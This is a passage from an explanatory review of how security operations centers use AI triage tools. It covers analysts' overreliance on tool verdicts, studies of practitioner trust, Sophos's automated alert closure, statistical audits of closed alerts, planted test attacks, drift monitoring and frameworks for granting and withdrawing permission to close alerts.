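This shows that people can improve a flawed draft, but not that the AI's help caused the advantage. The originals came from live work in 2022 and 2023, whereas the edited versions came from an experiment devoted to writing good summaries. Participants in that experiment also wrote some summaries from scratch, which would have been a fairer comparison, but the raters did not see them. Kramer and colleagues also report which summaries people preferred, but not how many factual errors survived the editing, which would have measured overreliance.

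Editing a summary is easier to do well than reviewing a triage verdict, because the investigation is over and most of the facts are on record. Even so, one participant found it mentally taxing to look for errors in a summary of an incident they hadn't worked on. Another valued writing summaries because it let them check that the whole investigation made sense. An analyst who receives a finished explanation of an alert may skip that check.

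### Shared advice and shared errors

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to 21 master's students in two focus groups. Eleven worked without AI, and ten could use any LLM. The LLM users did better on most easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them recognized that one legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of the others.

On one of the hardest questions, several students using LLMs chose a wrong defense against an attack. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that people accept fluent but incorrect advice. That may well have happened here, but they do not report what the models advised, so the students may instead have misread or ignored good advice. The researchers also used small groups and did not assign students to them at random.

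In another hard task, students matched four defenses to four threats. The paper's text and chart give different results. According to the text, LLM users often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies) to unsuitable threats, but in the chart all of them matched it to ransomware, which is a sensible choice. The chart also shows that LLM users all gave the same answer for each of two defenses, while the unaided students' answers varied widely. If a shared answer is wrong, a second analyst who consults the same model is unlikely to catch the error.

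Agreement between AI tools can mislead people too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI assistance. Teams abandoned a correct first answer for wrong advice 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Displaying "confirmed by a second model" in a SOC may therefore increase analysts' overreliance on AI.

### What practitioners say about trust

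Trust is an attitude, and interviews or online discussions can reveal it. They cannot show how often people follow wrong advice.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 posts about LLMs in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from Reddit's largest cybersecurity forum. Posters most often described LLMs as decision support, less often as triage systems whose output a person checks, and only rarely as tools that handle an attack from start to finish on their own. Many reported efficiency gains but worried about unreliable answers, the work of verifying them, and security risks.

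Such posts are candid, but the researchers could not confirm who wrote them, and people who post about AI may hold stronger views than their colleagues. Products have also changed since the last posts, so the finding that practitioners rarely let LLMs act alone may already be out of date.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All had used LLMs. One, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used an LLM application to help triage impossible-travel alerts. Most of the others preferred assistance to automation in incident analysis.

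Participants in almost all interviews rated overreliance the highest of the five risks the researchers listed. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, fatigue, convincing explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. A manager described how people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then skip another, until the model is making decisions that no one chose to hand over. Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms.

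A few participants admitted they did not always verify the output. The true number could be higher, because people may overstate how carefully they check. The researchers had also defined overreliance for participants before asking them to rate it, which may have made overreliance seem more important. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarizes another study, of 28 professionals from 26 organizations, which also found widespread LLM use and concerns about reliability and verification.

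*Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues) cites a ten-month study of records of GPT-4 use by 45 SOC analysts. They used it mainly to interpret commands and system data, and seldom for final decisions. These analysts chose when to ask for help. They may rely differently on a triage agent, which shows them a verdict whether or not they asked for one.

Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behavior. In the West Point experiment, cadets and the public had almost the same average score on a trust questionnaire, 0.61 and 0.59, although the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between people's trust scores and their tendency to follow wrong advice. A center can survey its analysts to learn whether they like a new tool, but it needs to test them on cases with known answers to learn whether they can spot the tool's errors.

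### Hiding the verdict at first

One way to reduce overreliance is to ask analysts for their own judgment before they see the tool's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they receive advice, and cites research in which such steps reduced overreliance. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite studies in which people decided more accurately when they formed a view first, then used the AI to check it.

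Bono's trial did not test this order, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the effects. Suppose a senior analyst reviews every email that either the agent or the first analyst calls malicious. If the first analyst judges without seeing the agent's verdict, as the Control group did, about 97% of malicious emails reach the senior analyst (80% + 20% × 83%), compared with about 91% if the first analyst sees it. But hiding the verdict also sends more harmless emails to the senior analyst, 38% rather than 18%.

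Hiding verdicts therefore takes a lot of analyst time, and a center might do it only for alerts on valuable systems or for a random sample of alerts. The random sample would also record what analysts concluded before they saw the verdict, which is needed to measure how much they rely on it. Hiding the verdict works only if the interface doesn't reveal it in other ways, such as by putting every flagged alert at the top of the queue.

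### Showing evidence and gaps

Explanations can increase overreliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For the sign-in alert, the explanation "activity is consistent with VPN use" is hard to check. A link to the VPN record, showing the account, address and connection time, lets the analyst confirm or reject the claim in seconds.

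When a tool selects evidence, it can draw analysts' attention away from the rest. Ziadeh and Knoche note that tired users may look only at the parts of a text or image that the AI has highlighted. The hand-over should therefore include evidence against the verdict and easy access to the original logs.

Missing evidence deserves the same prominence. A sample explanation in Bono's paper, for an email judged not malicious, mentions that the sender is new and that its domain's reputation is unknown, but treats neither as a reason for concern. An analyst would find it easier to disagree with the verdict if a separate list showed these unknowns, along with any searches that failed or returned nothing. Such a list would be especially useful because the agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues often took empty searches as proof that an alert was harmless. None of the studies described here tested whether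 listing gaps helps analysts catch a tool's errors, so this recommendation rests on reasoning rather than a trial.

### Showing confidence and explanations

Displayed confidence can help analysts decide where to look more closely, provided the numbers are calibrated, but people do not always respond to it. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser, whether AI or human, had extensive testing and training, and told others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers about twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the public's behavior hardly changed. These descriptions were of the adviser in general, so the result may not apply to confidence scores for individual alerts.

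A good track record can encourage overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Telling analysts a tool's general accuracy does not help them identify which verdicts are wrong. The Aware group in Bono's trial knew that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, but this warning did not prevent the rise in missed attacks.

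Written explanations have a similar weakness if the model can produce equally fluent explanations for wrong and right verdicts. Many practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted reasoning and sources, but one warned that cited sources are not always reliable, and another that LLMs can give sound reasoning for a wrong conclusion. Hahn and colleagues mention an explainable AI tool that analysts in a working security team hardly used and that did not make them more accurate. In Bono's trial, the Aware group saw verdicts and explanations together, so the harm from a persuasive explanation remains unknown. A follow-up trial could show one group of analysts only the verdict, another the verdict with an explanation, and a third only links to the evidence, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

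## Closing alerts without review and checking the result

If a tool wrongly closes the sign-in alert, no analyst opens it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the intruder does visible damage. Some products, such as Microsoft's phishing agent, still close every alert they classify as harmless. A center that allows this needs another way to find the alerts that were wrongly closed.

### How Sophos's AACT closes alerts

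The security company Sophos monitors other organizations' networks, and its analysts triage the alerts. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system that learns from those analysts' decisions. It works in five steps:

1. AACT assigns the alert to a category, usually according to the detector and rule that raised it. Six months of alerts fell into 4,002 categories.
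2. It looks up how often analysts investigated earlier alerts in that category over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for this customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts, machines and programs named in the alert.
3. It adds a few other facts, such as how long ago the customer last had an alert of this kind.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these inputs into a probability that an analyst would open an investigation.
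5. AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold. Otherwise it ranks the alert for analysts and shows them a score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons for it.

Suppose analysts investigated 1% of a customer's foreign sign-in alerts over the past month, and none of this employee's. The new alert would probably get a low score, and AACT would close it without checking whether the employee was using a VPN, because AACT predicts what analysts would do but doesn't examine the evidence they would use.

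This design adapts quickly because analysts' decisions reach the system within five minutes. One weakness is that AACT sets an account's investigation rate to zero both when analysts have handled no recent alerts about it and when they have dismissed every one. Other inputs, such as the number of recent alerts, may help the classifier distinguish the two cases.

During six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%.

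### What the 1.36% measures

The paper defines a false negative as an alert that AACT closed although it deserved an investigation. In a separate test on public data, the reported rate is the share of alerts deserving an investigation that AACT closed. The live figure probably has the same meaning, but the paper gives no formula for it, so it could instead be the share of closures that were wrong.

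The two readings imply very different numbers of errors. AACT closed about 1.9 million alerts, so if 1.36% of closures were wrong, it made about 25,700 errors. In a six-month dataset from the same company, analysts investigated 13.5% of all alerts. If that share also held for the 3.1 million alerts, the first reading implies about 5,800 errors, or 0.3% of closures. Either number could fit the paper's statement that each customer had fewer than one wrong closure a week, if Sophos had at least about 1,000 customers.

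To find errors, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The sample gave each category equal weight so that rare kinds of alert were not lost among common ones. This is a good way to find weak spots, but the sample's error rate is not the error rate among all closures. Suppose AACT closes 9,900 alerts of a common type, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 100 of a rare type, 5% of them wrongly. A sample of 100 from each type would have an error rate of about 2.6%, while the true rate is about 0.15%. Weighting each type's error rate by its number of closures corrects this. Turcotte and colleagues do not report whether they made this correction, how many alerts they sampled or the margin of error.

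### Agreement with analysts is not accuracy

AACT's rate measures disagreement with analysts about what to investigate, not missed attacks. Many of the alerts that analysts investigate may turn out to be harmless, and if AACT closes an alert for a real attack that analysts would also have dismissed, the closure counts as correct.

Suppose analysts recognize 80% of attacks, and AACT closes 1.36% of the ones they would have recognized. Together they miss 21.1% of attacks, compared with 20% when analysts work alone. If the analysts who check the sample make the same mistakes as before, the audit will show only the 1.36%. The combined miss rate could be lower in practice if a shorter queue helps analysts recognize more attacks.

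In the paper's one test against known attacks, which used the public dataset, AACT closed 95% of alerts and missed 9.0% of the attack-related ones. A simple rule based only on how often each category had been malicious closed the same number and missed 12.4%. The test used a different threshold from the live one. Its simulated analysts always gave the correct label, so it doesn't show how human error affects AACT.

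Wrong closures are also harder to correct than false alarms. An analyst who opens a false alarm can mark it as one, but nobody opens a closed alert. At Sophos, any alert that analysts leave out of an investigation is immediately labeled "benign". According to Turcotte and colleagues, customers report most wrong labels, but they can report only the ones they notice.

AACT does not train on its own closures, but analysts' mistakes still affect it because their recent decisions are its main input. If an analyst dismisses several alerts about a hijacked account, the account's investigation rate falls, and AACT becomes more likely to close the next one.

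During live use, AACT wrongly closed some alerts, but in all but two cases the same security events had also produced other alerts that it passed on. Turcotte and colleagues traced both exceptions to analysts' wrong labels. They suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. There may have been other wrong closures among those that nobody sampled.

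### When many analysts were wrong about 3CX

Agreement between analysts can also mislead, as it did in March 2023, when attackers hid malware in 3CX's desktop phone app. The company had more than 600,000 customers, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. SentinelOne (2023) reported that its security software began detecting suspicious behavior by the app on March 22 and quarantined the installers.

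Customers discussed the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* describes a post that listed signs of an attack, including code injected into another program's memory. Other customers were already writing exceptions for the app because they assumed that signed software from its maker was safe. 3CX's support staff first replied on March 28 and told customers to contact SentinelOne.

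3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had done its own check by scanning the app on VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. The scan found nothing, so 3CX treated SentinelOne's alert as a false positive. A second scan a few days later gave the same result (Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) carries an excerpt). On March 29, the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly. The next day, 3CX apologized and confirmed that versions of its Windows and Mac apps were affected.

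The clean scans were weak evidence, like an empty search in a log that may not have recorded the attack. Waiting for more signs would not have helped much either, because the malware delayed its next step. Huntress' *3cx voip software compromise supply chain threats* reports a delay of seven days, while MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* gives a random delay of one to four weeks. 3CX said the vast majority of systems with the affected files were never infected, but customers could not have known this when they dismissed the alerts.

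People made these decisions, not an AI triage tool, but a tool that learned from them would probably have made the same mistake at many more organizations. Fortinet reported that many organizations had set exceptions, and ReversingLabs reported that managed security providers had too. Giving extra weight to labels that several analysts agreed on would have made such a tool more confident that the app was harmless.

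### Random audits of closed alerts

The simplest check is to have analysts examine a random sample of the alerts closed without review. If a share q of all these alerts were attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − q)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, so a center that finds no attacks in a sample of that size can be 95% confident that the share is at most q.

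The table applies this to the imaginary center with 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attack-related, where the tool closes about 9,890. It assumes ten minutes per check:

| Highest share of attacks among closures | Closures to check, with no attack found | Analyst hours | Miss rate this share would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 50,000 | 1% |

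A limit of 0.1% on the share of closed alerts that are attacks would let the tool wrongly close 9.9 of this center's 10 attacks a day. An audit that found no attacks in 3,000 closed alerts therefore could not rule out a tool that closed nearly every attack. Showing that the tool misses no more than 1% of attacks would mean checking as many alerts as it closes in a month, which defeats the purpose of closing them without review.

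These figures also assume that the auditors recognize every attack. If they recognize only 80%, the first sample must grow from 3,000 to about 3,750. If the audit finds one attack, a center needs about 4,700 checks to support the same 0.1% limit. Closures caused by the same scanner also provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated closures, so an audit should limit how many it takes from one source.

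Auditors should judge the sampled alerts before they see the tool's verdict. Sophos's interface shows analysts AACT's score, and the paper doesn't mention hiding it for sampled alerts. A low score may have made analysts more willing to dismiss those alerts.

### Checking risky closures more often

An audit can find more errors for the same effort if it focuses on the closures most likely to be wrong or to cause serious damage. These include closures of alerts that scored near the threshold, involved administrator accounts, or were of a new kind. Closures that followed searches that returned no results also deserve extra checks, even if the tool, like AIDA, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

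Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are risky and 9,000 routine. Attacks make up 0.5% of the risky closures and 0.01% of the routine ones, so there are about six attacks in total. If analysts check 1,000 closures at random, they will find 0.6 attacks on average. If they check 800 risky closures and 200 routine ones, they will find about four on average.

To estimate the total number of wrong closures, the center counts each attack it finds as 1 divided by the chance that the audit would select that alert. An attack among the risky closures had an 80% chance of selection, so it counts as 1.25, while one among the routine closures had a 2.2% chance and counts as about 45. Finding a single attack among the routine closures therefore raises the estimate by about 45, which makes the result uncertain. The audit still has to include some routine closures, because otherwise the center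 could never discover that the tool was misclassifying attacks as routine.

### Planting known attacks

A center that stages its own attacks knows the correct answer in advance, so it doesn't have to search thousands of harmless closures for a rare mistake. If it plants 299 attacks and the tool closes none of them, the center can be 95% confident that the tool misses at most 1% of such attacks. The random audit needed about 300,000 checks to establish the same limit.

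Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, built free software for this. They compare the method to one used at LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves, which tests its detectors by injecting artificial signals. SAIBERSOC has four parts:

1. A library holds recordings of network traffic from separate phases of an attack, such as scanning a network or exploiting a vulnerability.
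2. A generator combines the recordings into a complete attack and changes the addresses to match the center's own network.
3. An injector plays the attack into the center's sensors, mixed with ordinary traffic, at a time the analysts don't know.
4. A reporting tool compares the analysts' findings with the known details of the attack.

Rosso and colleagues tested the method with 124 students who worked as analysts on a university's real monitoring system. The students faced two attacks, under either a good or a bad configuration of the system. The method detected the difference in accuracy between the configurations and showed no difference where none should exist. This is useful evidence that planted attacks can be used to compare two setups, although students are not professional analysts and the experiment involved no AI triage tool.

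Planted attacks test the whole process from detection rules to human review, so a center should record which step failed when an attack is missed. If no rule raised an alert, the triage tool is not at fault. If the tool escalated the alert and the analyst dismissed it, the human review failed.

The main limitation is that people can plant only attacks they have thought of. A tool may do well on recordings of old attacks and still close an alert about a new one. It may also learn to recognize planted attacks, for example from an address that appears only in them. With a system like AACT, the center would have to remove the planted alerts from the decision history afterwards, or those alerts would raise the scores of the accounts and machines used in the test.

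### Reopening closures after an incident

A confirmed intrusion gives a center new information about alerts it has already closed. If the sign-in alert turns out to be an attack, analysts should search for closed alerts that involve the same account, address, computer or file. They should also reopen alerts that were closed for the same reason. If the tool wrongly accepted "approved VPN" once, it may have done so for other accounts. After CrowdStrike's report on 3CX, for example, a center could have deleted its exceptions for the phone app and reopened every alert whose closure named the app.

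This works only if the tool records why it closed each alert and which evidence it used, and if the logs are still available. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before detection, so the search should probably go back at least several weeks. The median for espionage is 122 days, so important logs should probably be kept much longer.

Reopened closures are valuable examples of the tool's mistakes, but they cannot give its miss rate, because they leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

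### Watching for drift

A tool can get worse after its last test because attackers, software or logs change. The clearest sign would be a rising miss rate, but the center doesn't know the correct answers for most closures. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the tool's scores. It compares the average score in the older and newer parts of a recent period. If the difference is too large, analysts label a batch of events, and the method updates the model with their answers. Half of the batch is events with scores closest to the threshold, and half is events with the highest scores.

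In a test on a public dataset of about 3.4 million events, this reduced false alarms per million harmless events from 27,023 to 21,271, using only 382 labels. The number of missed attack events stayed at 3,280 because most updates happened before or after the 47-minute attack. On a second dataset, false alarms fell by 43%, but in periods that contained attacks, the average share of attack events detected fell from 82% to 72%.

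Other ways of adjusting the model did far more harm. A stricter threshold nearly eliminated false alarms on the first dataset, but missed attack events rose from 3,280 to 22,273. When the method labeled random events after each alarm instead, the updated model flagged almost every harmless event. A drift alarm should therefore lead to an audit before it triggers changes to a working tool.

Ndichu and colleagues call their alarm a heuristic sign that scores have shifted, since a shift doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has become less accurate. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the tool still works, because attacks are too rare to change the average score much. If the scores of 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would fall by 0.0008. The labeling rule can miss the same failure because it mostly selects alerts that score near or above the threshold.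 It rarely selects the lowest-scoring alerts, so random audits and planted attacks have to cover those.

### Granting and withdrawing permission to close

A center does not have to trust a tool with every kind of alert at once. It could let the tool close reports of spam, for example, while a person still reviews every sign-in alert for an administrator. READY, the September 2026 framework that Chatrath and colleagues tested on patient records, offers a way to make such decisions. It evaluates the tool together with the people who review its uncertain cases:

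reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the tool decides alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. Developers choose the confidence threshold on one half of the test cases, then test it unchanged on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target.

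This requirement can change the outcome. With a target of 76%, GLM-5.2 needed the least human review, 10.9% of cases, and its measured reliability was 76.2%. But the lower limit was 72.5%, so the model didn't qualify. It decided so many cases alone that even perfect reviewers could not have raised the lower limit to the target.

READY also calculates how accurate reviewers must be for a model to qualify. Claude Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89.0%. These break-even figures are more informative than the qualification alone because Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate of 90% and did not measure it.

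For alert triage, the target has to be the share of attacks caught rather than overall reliability. READY allows a separate limit on severe failures, which could serve this purpose. Suppose a center wants to catch at least 75% of the attacks that raise one type of alert. If it plants 59 such attacks and the tool escalates them all, the center can be 95% confident that the tool escalates at least 95% of such attacks. Analysts then have to recognize at least 79% of the escalated attacks (0.75 / 0.95) to meet the target. If tests show that they recognize only 70%, the center should not let the tool close these alerts, even though the tool made no mistake in the test.

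A center that decides separately for each alert type whether to allow closure without review needs separate evidence for each type. A clean audit of 3,000 closures for each of Sophos's 4,002 categories would take about 12 million checks, almost four times the number of alerts AACT processed in six months. To reduce the number of checks, a center could group similar types, rely more on planted attacks, and leave rare types to analysts.

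The law may require less than this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and stay aware of automation bias. It requires oversight to match the risk, but does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Most triage tools probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components for critical infrastructure.

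Permission should also end when the evidence behind it no longer applies. READY requires new test runs after a material change to the model, its tools or the mix of cases, but a new target or review cost requires only recalculating from existing results. A SOC could likewise require new tests when a vendor updates the model, a log source changes or a detection rule starts to produce a different kind of alert. It could also suspend closures of a given type after a drift alarm or a serious missed attack, or when analysts' recognition of planted attacks falls below the required level. During the suspension, analysts would review the alerts and the tool would keep recording its verdicts so that the SOC could test it again.
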